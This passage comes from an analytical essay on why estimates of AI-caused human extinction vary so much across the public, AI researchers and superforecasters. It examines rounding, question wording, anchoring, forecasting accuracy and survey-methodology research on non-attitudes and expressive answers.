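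In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh broadly divides the possible causes of human extinction into threats from outside, such as asteroids, and threats that people create, such as war. Natural threats are easier to estimate because they have existed for much longer than humans have.

An asteroid roughly 10 kilometres across wiped out most of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago. If an impact of that size happens about once every 66 million years, the chance of one between 2022 and 2100 is about 1 in 850,000. This is a rough calculation from a single event, and some people might survive such an impact. But it is close to the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of the chance that an asteroid causes human extinction, which is about one in a million. *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* (2023), an article by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours,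 cites Ord's figure when discussing YouGov's poll.

Fossils help limit estimates of the total extinction risk from natural threats. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which corresponds to a chance of about 0.008% (1 in 13,000) of dying out over the same 78 years. The superforecasters' median for extinction from natural causes other than disease was 0.0043%, about half that.

Humanity's own survival also suggests that the natural risk is low. If natural causes had a 1% chance of killing everyone each century, the chance of surviving the roughly 3,000 centuries since our species appeared would be about one in ten trillion. This argument needs some care because only survivors can make the calculation, a problem that fossil evidence from other mammals does not have.

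These estimates make natural extinction a good test question for lay respondents. Anyone who has to answer in whole percentages must either say 0% or overstate the risk by a factor of more than 100. The graduates' other answers were 5% for extinction from all causes, 2% for AI and 2% for nuclear war. A person who gave exactly those answers would have at most about 1% left for everything else. If they assigned even a quarter of that 1% to natural extinction, their estimate would be about 30 times the rate that fossils suggest.

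YouGov's 2023 poll asked Americans to rate the likelihood of nine possible causes of human extinction, including asteroids, in words rather than as numerical probabilities. Nuclear weapons ranked first and AI seventh, with 44% calling AI a somewhat or very likely cause. Asteroids ranked above AI, so at least 44% must have said the same of them. For a worldwide inability to have children, which 80,000 Hours considers quite unlikely, the figure was 36%.

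The asteroid result is weaker evidence that lay people exaggerate remote dangers than it seems, even though it can be compared with a physical estimate, because the question had no deadline. About 15 impacts as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs can be expected on Earth over the next billion years. A respondent thinking that far ahead could reasonably call extinction by asteroid likely, provided that nothing else had killed everyone first. Few people probably think on that timescale when they answer a poll, but we cannot tell from their answers that they were thinking of this century.

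### Threats on a list and threats that come to mind

AI ranks much lower among extinction risks than a median of 15% might suggest. When Rethink Priorities asked US adults in April 2023 to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a list, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI. The graduates in the tournament's survey had given nuclear war and AI the same probability.

These results would be compatible even if the samples were alike. Suppose everyone in a survey thinks that nuclear war has a 2.2% chance of ending humanity and AI a 1.8% chance. They will all pick nuclear war from a list, but if they round to whole numbers, they will write 2% for both. A low rank for AI is therefore not evidence that people consider extinction from AI practically impossible.

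In their British survey, Elsey and Moss asked people to write down three threats rather than choose from a list. They sorted the answers into categories with the help of an AI model and checked the results by hand. The table compares their estimates for the British population with the results of a 2023 YouGov poll in which people in Britain could choose up to three threats from a list.

| Threat | Picked from a list (2023) | Named without a list (2024) |
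|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war or weapons | 55% | 42% |
| Climate change | 38% | 58% |
| Pandemics | 29% | 37% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 20% | 25% |
| AI | 17% | 9% |

Most percentages should be higher in the open survey, which had no list, because nearly everyone in it named three threats, while the YouGov respondents seem to have picked about two on average. The percentages for climate change, pandemics and cosmic events did rise, but AI's fell by almost half. The percentage for nuclear war also fell, because many people just wrote "war", which Elsey and Moss counted separately. With all kinds of war and weapons of mass destruction combined, the figure was 75%.

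Elsey and Moss offer two possible explanations for AI's drop. Some people may never have thought of AI as a cause of extinction, but find the idea plausible once they see it on a list. Others may have thought of it but feared looking silly, and seeing it on a list reassures them that it is an acceptable answer. In similar open surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of such dangers, about 7% of American and 11% of Dutch respondents named AI.

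People could also name asteroids more often than AI without considering them more dangerous. Most learned as children that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs, so it is an obvious answer to a question about extinction. Respondents also have to name three causes, even if they think the total risk is one in a million.

A question about the probability of extinction from AI prompts respondents even more than a list of threats does, because it names only AI and asks for a number. Many respondents in the survey with the 15% median may have been considering the possibility for the first time, and they had no more familiar danger to compare it with. If the questionnaire had first asked about nuclear war and asteroids, some might have given AI a lower number to keep it below nuclear war, and others a higher one to keep it above asteroids.

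### Estimates that rise and fall together

If some people tend to give high probabilities in general, those with high estimates for AI should also have high estimates for other dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute did find that, among the tournament's forecasters and experts, those who gave higher probabilities for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear and biological risks.

When the institute later checked the tournament's short-range questions, it found that members of the public who had predicted those events more accurately had also given lower estimates of extinction for every danger, not only AI. They may have been better with probabilities, or may have taken more care over the survey. Their short-range accuracy doesn't show that their estimates of extinction were right.

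A gloomy view of the future could also produce high estimates for every danger, even in people who have no difficulty with small probabilities. The graduates were gloomy about how long humanity would last, but less so about government and happiness. Williams reports that they expected 60% of the world's people to live under autocratic governments in 2100, compared with about 71% in 2022. The superforecasters were less hopeful, at 65.5%. The graduates also expected 80% of Americans to describe themselves as happy in 2100, a little below the superforecasters' 87%.

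The graduates and the superforecasters gave similar answers to questions where the answer was in the middle of the percentage scale. They differed by large factors on very small probabilities and on very large numbers, such as how many people have yet to be born. General pessimism alone would not produce that pattern. A more likely explanation is that people struggle to estimate quantities far outside their experience, whether or not those quantities concern AI.

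Studies of known causes of death suggest that people don't exaggerate every danger by the same factor. They overestimated deaths from botulism enormously and underestimated deaths from strokes. Measuring this general error on natural causes of extinction may therefore not show how much to correct the estimate for AI. For example, if people gave natural extinction a 1% chance and the true figure were 0.008%, their answer would be about 125 times too high. Dividing the graduates' 2% for AI by 125 would give 0.016%, but that would be correct only if they exaggerated both risks by the same factor. There is no record of past extinctions from AI or nuclear war to show whether people overestimate or underestimate those risks. If the true chance of extinction from AI were 10%, the same tendency that makes people overestimate the risk from asteroids could be making them underestimate the risk from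 AI.

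## Whether researchers and forecasters show the same distortions

AI researchers and superforecasters also have to turn a vague view of an unprecedented event into a percentage. They know more about AI or forecasting than most lay respondents, but leading questions, suggestive examples and rounding could still affect their answers.

### The wording of the researcher survey

The best-known estimates from AI researchers come from a survey in October 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), contacted nearly everyone who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals the year before, and 2,778 people (15%) responded. Each answered one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In another question, respondents assumed that AI will one day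 reach a very high level and divided 100% probability among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad.

| Question (shortened) | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The long-run effect of high-level AI is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

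Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could end humanity, so it cannot be more likely to do so than AI advances as a whole. Yet the researchers asked about losing control gave higher probabilities than those asked about AI advances in general. The gap between the means, 3.2 points, is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The medians in 2022 were also 5% for the general question and 10% for the one about control. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. But as a group, the researchers resemble the analysts who in 1982 thought a diplomatic break was more likely when the question gave a reason for it.

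The fourth question's mean was little more than half that of the first, although it should have drawn the highest answers because it assumes very capable AI and covers any extremely bad outcome. Respondents had to divide 100% among several outcomes, which may discourage high answers because every point given to disaster must come from another outcome. The format also makes tiny probabilities awkward to enter. Someone who puts disaster at one in a million would have to type 0.0001 and make the other numbers add up to 99.9999, and most people would round.

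Wording therefore changes researchers' answers by a factor of about two. Comparing this with the graduates' factor of 600,000 would be unfair, because the researchers' four questions all asked for percentages and none came with a list of rare events.

Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist, objected more broadly in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey framed its questions from the viewpoint of people who already worry about existential risk. Grace, who led the survey, replies to such criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. The invitation did not mention risk, and half of the respondents saw questions about everyday harms such as misinformation before any mention of extinction. In 2024 Grace asked people who had declined the survey to explain why. Only 12 did, and two of them wanted to avoid consequences they expected from such research.

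A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers, "What worries you most about AI?" The team's article, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, concludes that existential threat was not the researchers' main concern. This doesn't contradict a median of 5%, because a researcher can worry most about misinformation and still see a 5% chance of extinction. The University College London survey had a response rate of 4%, which makes it more vulnerable to differences between people who reply and people who don't.

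More recent probabilities are hard to find. Grace repeated the survey in 2024. The next summer, Grace replied to AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, that the results should be out soon, but they do not seem to have appeared. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI. Their probabilities of extinction can't be inferred from that result, because a person could hold that view with an estimate of 1% or 50%.

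### What researchers mean by 5%

If researchers use small percentages as loosely as the graduates seem to, they might answer 5% when they believe the chance is far smaller. Grace gives several reasons to doubt this. Someone who believed the chance was 0.0001% and felt they had to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. Many researchers answered 10% or more, and it would be strange if they meant what they said while colleagues who answered 5% believed the chance was almost zero. Researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher numbers, although they have had more chances to compare the risk with other rare events.

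The last of these reasons is the weakest, because people who think the danger is large have more cause to think about it. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit on existential risk gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, but few people who consider the danger negligible would have attended.

A stricter check is to suppose that everyone who answered below 10% really meant one in a billion. The median on the question about control would still be 10%, because at least half of the respondents gave 10% or more. But on the questions with 5% medians, more than half of the respondents gave less than 10%, so those medians would drop sharply, as the graduates' did.

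The number 5 also comes up suspiciously often. The median was 5% in 2016, and every median since has been either 5% or 10%. AI Impacts calculates that the 45th percentile of the extinction answers is also 5%, so at least one respondent in twenty must have given exactly that figure. Researchers who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of very capable machines had a median of 5% too. This shows, as Grace argues, that worried researchers did not inflate the result by answering the survey in disproportionate numbers. But it also suggests that 5% may be what technically educated people write when they mean "unlikely, but worth taking seriously", however much they know about the subject.

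The obvious test would be to ask researchers the one-in-X question. Karger said in 2024 that the institute had not tried it on experts or superforecasters, and a year later Grace still knew of only the original observation of the effect. These groups' estimates might fall less than the public's, because experts usually had opinions about AI before being surveyed and superforecasters regularly work with probabilities. Grace and colleagues think that expertise and quantitative training might weaken the effect among researchers, though they accept that it could still apply to some extent. However, superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that rarely involved extremely small probabilities, so their practice may not help much below 1%.

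The institute's questionnaire after the tournament is the closest thing to a retest. The superforecasters' median was 0.225%, down from 0.38% in the tournament. Some of them had dropped out, and the question still asked for a percentage. Their answers were therefore fairly stable when little had changed, but we can't infer from this how they would respond to a new format.

### The forecasts that participants read first

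Tournament participants received background material on AI risk that listed seven earlier forecasts: 5%, 1 in 10, 5%, 5%, "0 to 10%", 0.05% and 5%. A commentator noticed that four of the seven were 5% and suspected that the experts had been reluctant to stray from that figure. The experts' median was 6% in the private first stage and 3% at the end.

The superforecasters saw the same list and still finished at 0.38%. The commentator suggested that they were better at resisting anchors and had noticed that most of the forecasts on the list came from one circle of people, who might share the same errors. The experts may have been anchored even without the list, since many of them probably knew the earlier figures already. An anchor can also lower estimates. One participant, who put extinction from AI at 22%, thought that others had taken the 10% on the list as the alarmist position and had not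 wanted to seem more extreme. Finding out which way the list moved estimates would require a comparison group that saw a different list or none.

The way the institute recruited its experts may have affected their median forecast as much as what they had read. About 42% of the experts had attended meetups of effective altruism, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement has long treated AI as a grave danger. The experts' median could therefore be a poor guide to expert opinion in general, even if each expert reported their own view accurately.

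Karger and colleagues also found that the participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and that they overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. This pattern has little to do with how people handle numbers. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no result will soon show whether they were right. If so, sceptics and lay respondents could do the same.

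### Even chances and impossible answers

Experts also say "fifty-fifty". The astronomer Martin Rees wrote in 2003 that the odds of our present civilisation surviving the century were "no better than fifty-fifty". He may have meant a considered estimate of 50%, or he may have been expressing serious worry without a particular number in mind. "No better than" also allows for any lower chance of survival.

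A more systematic example is the researcher survey's question about the argument for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems that do nearly all research make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median researcher gave the argument an "about even chance", or 41–60%, of being broadly correct. Since AI changed enormously over those seven years, an answer that stayed in the middle could easily mean "I don't know", although shifts in opposite directions could also have cancelled out. The researchers were never asked whether they meant an even chance or were unsure, as older Americans were in the Health and Retirement Study.

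Some researchers gave impossible answers. An event that has happened by 2033 has also happened by 2043, so its probability cannot be lower for the later date. But 196 of the 2,778 researchers (7%) gave lower probabilities for later dates, and some others typed a year, such as 2033, when asked for a number of years. Grace and colleagues removed or repaired these answers. One tournament participant remembered team-mates making the same mistake about dates, and one forecaster putting the number of people yet to be born at under 100, far below the graduates' 9 billion.

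*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024, asking both groups the same questions about whether AI systems will ever have experiences. The researchers' median probability that such a system would exist was 1% for 2024, 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100. The public's medians were 5%, 30% and 60%, all closer to the middle of the scale. With g = 0.62 and p₀ = 42%, the formula for compression in log odds converts the researchers' medians to 5%, 31% and 60%, which nearly match the public's.

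We would expect this if the public compresses its answers more than researchers do. But nobody knows the right answers, so the researchers may be compressing theirs too. The survey's analysis also showed no significant difference between the two groups' overall forecasts.

The question format affected both groups' answers. Some respondents gave a probability for a fixed date, and others gave a date for a fixed probability. Researchers gave a median probability of 70% for 2100 in the first version, but their median date for a 90% chance in the second was also 2100. The public gave 60% for 2100 in the first version and put the 90% point at 2075 in the second. The second version did not let people answer "never", which probably explains some of the inconsistency. Still, the researchers were inconsistent in the same direction as the public, but less so.

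### One in a million, one in a billion and zero

One analyst compared the 88 superforecasters' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 on a logarithmic scale and found that the highest was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. If the highest had been 10%, the lowest would have been one in a trillion. This spread is hard to see on an ordinary chart, where the estimates cluster tightly near zero. At least a tenth of the superforecasters gave a probability below 1 in 5 million. Most of the 29 AI experts gave estimates between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty, but their estimates for 2030 spanned about ten orders of magnitude.

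Taken literally, a probability of zero means that no evidence could change the forecaster's mind, because Bayes' rule multiplies the old odds by the strength of the new evidence, and zero times anything is zero. Few superforecasters can have meant that, so those who answered 0% were probably rounding down, as some of the US adults who gave the same answer may have done.

Zeros hardly affect a median, but they are a problem for the geometric mean, which forecasters often use to combine probabilities. If nine people say 1% and a tenth says 0, the geometric mean is 0. An analyst can avoid this by replacing the zero with a very small number, but the result depends on the number chosen. With one in a million, the geometric mean is about 0.4%, and with one in a quadrillion (a 1 followed by 15 zeros), it is about 0.05%.

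It is doubtful whether anyone can tell a one-in-a-million chance of extinction from a one-in-a-billion chance, and a track record can't show that they can. Suppose 88 forecasters each made 100 independent forecasts of one in a million, and none of the 8,800 events happened. By a standard rule of thumb, the highest rate reasonably compatible with no events is 3 divided by the number of trials, which here is about 1 in 2,900. This record would therefore be compatible with a true chance of one in a billion, one in a million or one in 10,000.

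People can tell very small chances apart when they have something to calculate from, such as the rules of a lottery or the ages of impact craters. For AI, a forecaster can break the path to extinction into steps and multiply their probabilities, but each probability is a judgement. If there are five steps and the forecaster puts each probability too low by a factor of four, the combined estimate is too low by a factor of about a thousand, enough to turn one in a million into one in a billion. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million, which may be a careful estimate or may only reflect the use of "one in a million" as a stock phrase for a very small chance.

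### A share of the panel reported as a probability

Experts' numbers can also be distorted after the experts give them. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, with AI writing prize-worthy novels and independently developing cures for cancer. It gave 28% for slow progress.

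A reader who checked the questionnaire found that panellists had instead estimated what share of the panel would eventually choose each scenario as the closest match to the real state of AI in 2030. An expert who was sure that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, would have answered 23% for that scenario. The closest match could also be a poor one, so a panellist could choose the rapid scenario even if AI had cured no cancers. The institute accepted the criticism and rewrote the result as a forecast of what panellists would say.

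The difference affects how readers can use the panel's later risk estimates, which depend on how fast AI progresses. For the 2026 round, the Forecasting Research Institute reports the median expert's probabilities of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity.

| Catastrophe by | If progress to 2030 is slow | If progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
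| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

An overall estimate requires a probability for each scenario. If rapid progress had a 25% chance and slow progress 75%, the overall risk by 2100 would be 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%, or 4%. If the chances were 60% and 40%, it would be 6.8%. The risk in a moderate scenario would fall somewhere between the 2% for slow progress and the 10% for rapid progress. An analyst who used the original 23% as the weight for rapid progress would be treating a share of the panel as a probability.

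The experts' estimates are consistent with each other. Assuming rapid progress, their median estimates were 15% for catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and 10% for catastrophe from AI, which is two thirds of the total. When the institute calculated that share separately for each respondent, the median was also about two thirds. The graduates' answers on extinction dates and future births were not consistent in this way. The experts' estimates also change with the assumed rate of progress, as they should if the experts are reasoning about the risk and not just writing 5% out of habit. But nearly all of these medians are round figures, so the difference between 4% and 6% is not very informative.

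### The accuracy record

By 2025, outcomes were known for 38 of the tournament's short-range questions, including four about AI progress. The table shows the probabilities each group gave in 2022 to what happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
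| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. A common way to score a forecast is to square its distance from the outcome, so that 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. On these four results, the superforecasters would average 0.82 and the experts 0.58. Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than either group.

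The four results are not a representative sample of the forecasters' work. For example, both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 (superforecasters) or $3.50 (experts) per kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither group's individual forecasts were more accurate than a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur, and an answer of 50% on such questions is a large error.

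The public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which the Forecasting Research Institute compares to the distance between the 50th percentile and the 3rd. The gap is good evidence that experts and superforecasters handle ordinary probabilities better than educated lay people do. A tendency to overstate small probabilities may be one reason the public scored so low.

Short-run forecasting accuracy is much weaker evidence about extinction than about near-term events. Among the tournament's participants, it did not correlate significantly with any of the long-run risk estimates. Another group with very different opinions also forecast well. Three quarters of the forecasters in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction, and the group's median forecasts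 for tests of AI's research skills were mostly right.

The superforecasters' errors about AI could have lowered their estimate of extinction risk, because they expected powerful AI to arrive late. Correcting that might move them much of the way from 0.38% to the 1% they gave when asked to assume it would arrive by 2070, which is still only a third of the AI experts' 3%. The next forecasts can be checked in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

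## Whether the answers report beliefs or attitudes

Rounding, compression and anchoring can distort a probability only if the respondent has one in mind. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about whether survey respondents have anything that definite in mind. Most of that debate concerns policy opinions, but its tests also apply to someone who answers "10%" when asked for the chance that AI will cause human extinction.

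### Four readings of "10%"

The answer may report a stable belief that the person held before the survey and would state again next month. Or the person may have constructed the answer on the spot from whatever came to mind, such as a film, a news story or a helpful chatbot. Someone with no opinion may write 10 only because the form requires a number. Political scientists call such an answer a non-attitude. In an expressive answer, the person uses the number to convey worry about AI, or distrust of the companies that build it, and might not defend it as an estimate.

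| The answer is | Same question months later | New answer format | Money for accuracy | Policy views and behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stable belief | About the same number | An equivalent number | Little change | Related to the number |
| Constructed on the spot | Varies with recent news and earlier questions | Moves towards what the format suggests | Some change, after more thought | Loosely related |
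| A non-attitude | Random | Random, or copied from the form | "Don't know", if that also pays | Unrelated |
| Worry or distrust | Stable while the feeling lasts | Whatever sounds alarming in that format | Less alarming | Closely related to the feeling |

A single survey can contain all four kinds of answer, and some answers are mixtures.

### Opinions that change between interviews

The political scientist Philip Converse studied Americans who answered the same policy questions up to three times, about two years apart. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews. If everyone had answered by tossing a coin, 10 in 20 would have done so. If a share s of people have a fixed opinion and the rest toss a coin, the share on the same side twice is s + (1 − s)/2. Setting this equal to 13/20 gives s = 0.3, so on this simple model about three people in ten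 had a fixed opinion.

Converse also noticed that people's answers matched as closely four years apart as two years apart. If people gradually change their minds, their answers should drift further from the first one, whereas guesses are no further from it after four years than after two. On a question about the roles of government and private business in housing and electricity, the data almost perfectly fitted a model in which some people had fixed opinions and the rest guessed. Fewer than 20% of the electorate seemed to have a real opinion on that question. The model fitted other questions less well.

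People who had brought up an issue on their own gave much more stable answers about it. Answers to surveys about extinction from AI may therefore be unstable, since only about 9% of British adults named AI when asked for likely causes of human extinction.

Other researchers replied that people do have stable attitudes, and that their answers vary because survey questions are vague. Zaller and Feldman (1992) rejected both views in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*. They argued that most people have reasons for both sides of an issue, and answer according to the few that come to mind at that moment. When interviewers repeated two questions after six months, about half of the respondents gave the same answer, compared with about 30% expected by chance.

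Their best evidence against pure guessing is that earlier questions can shift answers in a predictable direction. In a Cold War experiment, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters work in the United States, compared with 73% of those who were first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia. The earlier question wouldn't affect people who were answering at random, but it could give others a new reason to say yes by making them think about fair treatment.

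In *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1987) studied these reasons directly by asking Americans what came to mind about three policy issues, then asking again about a month later. Almost everyone, including the least informed, had something relevant to say. Over the two interviews, about two thirds of respondents gave reasons on both sides of a given issue. Still, being able to comment when asked does not show that someone already had an opinion.

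An extinction question gives people similar freedom to choose what to think about. A respondent who remembers a machine uprising from a film may write 30%. On another day, the same person may remember a chatbot's silly mistake and write 2%. Both answers would be sincere, but neither would be the person's real estimate.

### Payment for correct answers

Democrats and Republicans often give different answers to factual questions. In 2010, 45% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats said that Barack Obama was born abroad. To find out whether people believe such answers, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, offered some participants small payments for answering correctly. The gap between the parties shrank by an average of about 55% in the first experiment and 60% in the second. Some participants in the second experiment could also earn money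 by admitting that they didn't know, and the gap among them was about 80% smaller than among people who received no payment.

The researchers' model shows why the payment for "don't know" matters. Suppose a Democrat must choose between two answers, one of which flatters the Democratic Party. Let p be the probability the person gives to the flattering answer being right, c the pleasure of supporting the party, and I the value of the payment. The flattering answer is then worth (1 + I)p + c, and the other is worth (1 + I)(1 − p). The Democrat gives the flattering answer when

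c ≥ (1 + I)(1 − 2p)

With p = 0.2 and no payment, c must be at least 0.6 for a person to cheer for their party. A payment with I = 1 raises that threshold to 1.2, so fewer people will cheer. When p = 0.5, the person has no idea of the truth and the threshold is zero however large the payment, so they lose nothing by cheering. Only a reward for saying "don't know" can change that person's answer.

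Later research suggests that these experiments found an unusually large effect. Across 44 American studies that used payments, appeals for honesty and other methods, the average gap between the parties fell by roughly a quarter, from about 19% of the answer scale to 14%.

Researchers also disagree about what the reduction means. A Republican who says that the economy is doing badly under a Democratic president may know that it is doing well. Or this person may think first of high prices, and remember a sister who easily found a job only if offered money for a correct answer. The unpaid answer would then be sincere, though one-sided and put together on the spot. Bullock and Lenz (2019), in *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, conclude that partisan gaps often do not come from sincere, considered differences of belief, but that it is difficult to establish what causes them.

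Malka and Adelman (2022), in *Expressive Survey Responding*, find only limited and ambiguous evidence that people deliberately give insincere answers. They argue that people often swap one factual claim for another to justify loyalties that hardly change. By analogy, someone opposed to AI might give extinction a 30% chance, be persuaded that 1% is more reasonable, and then oppose AI just as strongly because of job losses. The 30% answer would have been sincere in a sense, but it would not have been the reason for their opposition.

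When a survey pays for correct answers, people can look them up. The political scientist Matthew Graham avoided this problem after Donald Trump's return to power by paying people for correct predictions about the economy. He found no evidence of expressive answers, according to PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*. Surveys could reward forecasts of AI's near future in the same way, but they couldn't reward a correct prediction of extinction by 2100, because no one would be alive to be paid.

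The partisan studies are an imperfect guide, because a high estimate of extinction from AI does not obviously make either party look better. Kellogg Insight's *Answering Unasked Questions* (2012) describes a bias that may be a closer parallel. People who are frustrated that a survey leaves out what they want to say may express it through their answers to other questions. A diner who had terrible food and excellent service, but is asked only about the service, may rate the service as terrible to complain about the food. Similarly, a person who distrusts AI companies may give a high probability of extinction if the survey offers no other way to object. If so, asking about trust first should lower the estimate. No published survey of extinction from AI appears to have tested this.

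### Careless and joking answers

The clearest evidence that people give insincere survey answers also allows a rough estimate of how many answer carelessly. Researchers showed Americans photographs of the crowds at Obama's and Trump's inaugurations and asked which was larger. About 15% of Republicans chose Trump's visibly smaller crowd, and so did 4% of Democrats. Democrats had no partisan reason to choose it, so those who did were probably mistaken, inattentive or joking. The additional 11 points among Republicans probably reflect support for Trump.

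Careless answers can be more common in online surveys that anyone may join. In one such survey, which the Pew Research Center ran in 2022, 12% of adults under 30 claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

A July 2018 survey of 395 Americans on Mechanical Turk gives a rough upper limit on the share of people who answered carelessly about extinction itself. Participants typed the percent chance that humans would go extinct, from any cause, within 50, 100 and 500 years, and the analysis excluded anyone who entered a number above 100. For the 50-year question, 6% of participants answered 50% or more. If careless people type every number from 0 to 100 equally often, about half of them would answer 50% or more, so they could make up at most about 12% of the sample, even if every high answer came from them.

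If 12% of participants answered carelessly and their answers averaged 50%, they would contribute 6 percentage points to the mean, which was 8% for the 50-year question. Careless answers could account for most of that mean. They can't explain the 500-year results, where the mean was 29% and 30% of participants answered 50% or more, because people who ignore the question wouldn't give higher answers for a longer period.

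### Probabilities that predict events

Economists were long reluctant to ask people for probabilities, partly because they doubted the answers would mean anything. In his 2004 review, *Measuring Expectations*, the economist Charles Manski concluded that people are willing to answer such questions and that their answers about their own lives are informative.

The most striking example comes from the Health and Retirement Study, which asks older Americans for their chances of living to a given age. The economists Michael Hurd and Kathleen McGarry found that people who were still alive at the next interview had originally given probabilities about 50% higher than people who had died. Respondents also lowered their estimates after learning that they had a serious illness. If the answers were non-attitudes, they would not predict who died or change after a diagnosis.

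Many people in the same survey answered 50% when they were unsure, so a group's answers can contain real information even when some people are guessing. The survey also shows that ordinary people can use percentages to report beliefs about something as frightening as their own death.

But respondents know whether they smoke, what their doctor said last month and how long their parents lived. Most people have no comparable information about AI and human extinction. The survival studies show that people can express a belief as a percentage when they have one, but they don't show whether lay respondents have one about AI.

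### Coherence across time spans

The simplest test of coherence is that the probability a person gives for extinction should not fall as the period gets longer. The 2018 survey asked its three questions in random order, and the answers rose with the length of the period.

| | 50 years | 100 years | 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median probability | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Mean probability | 8% | 16% | 29% |
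| Share answering 0% | 34% | 20% | 7% |
| Median confidence (0–100) | 80 | 65 | 57 |

The medians are even close to what a constant risk would produce. At 5% per century, the chance of extinction would be about 23% over 500 years (1 − 0.95⁵) and about 2.5% over 50 years. The median answers were 20% and 1%. Few participants can have done this calculation, but each answered all three questions in a row. Anyone who remembered an earlier answer and understood that 500 years is much longer than 50 could produce a sensible-looking series by giving higher numbers for longer periods. The rising answers are good evidence that people paid attention and believe that more time means more danger, but weaker evidence that they believe the specific numbers they gave.

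At least 27% of participants gave a zero probability of extinction within 50 years but not within 500. They evidently used zero to mean "not any time soon" rather than "impossible".

The tournament's graduates also gave answers for three dates. Their medians for AI were 0.001% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100, and for nuclear war they were 1%, 1% and 2%. Neither series falls from one date to the next, so both pass the simplest test. The next table converts the medians into an average yearly risk within each period.

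| Period | AI | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2030 | 0.0001% | 0.13% |
| 2030–2050 | 0.05% | 0% |
| 2050–2100 | 0.02% | 0.02% |

The AI figures could describe a real view, in which dangerous systems appear after 2030 and people later learn to control them. The nuclear figures could not describe a real view, because hardly anyone would believe that nuclear war threatens humanity until 2030, poses no threat for the next twenty years and then becomes a threat again. Rounding may have made the first two nuclear medians equal, since 0.6% and 1.4% both round to 1%. The medians for different dates may also come from different people. But if most of the graduates had worked out how the risk of nuclear war grows over time, the first two medians would probably have differed.

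Even identical questions can produce very different medians. In 2017 Spencer Greenberg ran several surveys on Mechanical Turk about extinction within 50 years. Respondents chose from eighteen possible answers, six of them below 1%. Two samples of more than 200 people saw the same wording, but one had a median of 1% and the other 0.00001%. When about half of the answers are tiny and the rest are 1% or more, a few extra respondents can move the median that far, so the gap could arise even if nobody answered at random. The mean in Greenberg's surveys stayed between 11% and 18%.

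The format affects people's answers less when they are judging more ordinary probabilities. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, a straight line between the public's median probabilities for 2034 and 2100 gives about a 37% chance that an AI system with experiences will exist by 2050. Other members of the public were asked when the chance would reach 50%, and their median answer was 2050. The odds from the two formats differ by a factor of less than two, but the graduates' answers on extinction changed by a factor of hundreds of thousands with the one-in-X format and its examples.

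### Confidence, wording and policy views

In the 2018 survey, the most common confidence rating was 100 for all three time spans, on a slider from "I have no idea" to "I am totally sure", although the survey's author had expected people to admit that they were unsure. Yet when invited to comment at the end, 49 people wrote that they rarely or never think about human extinction.

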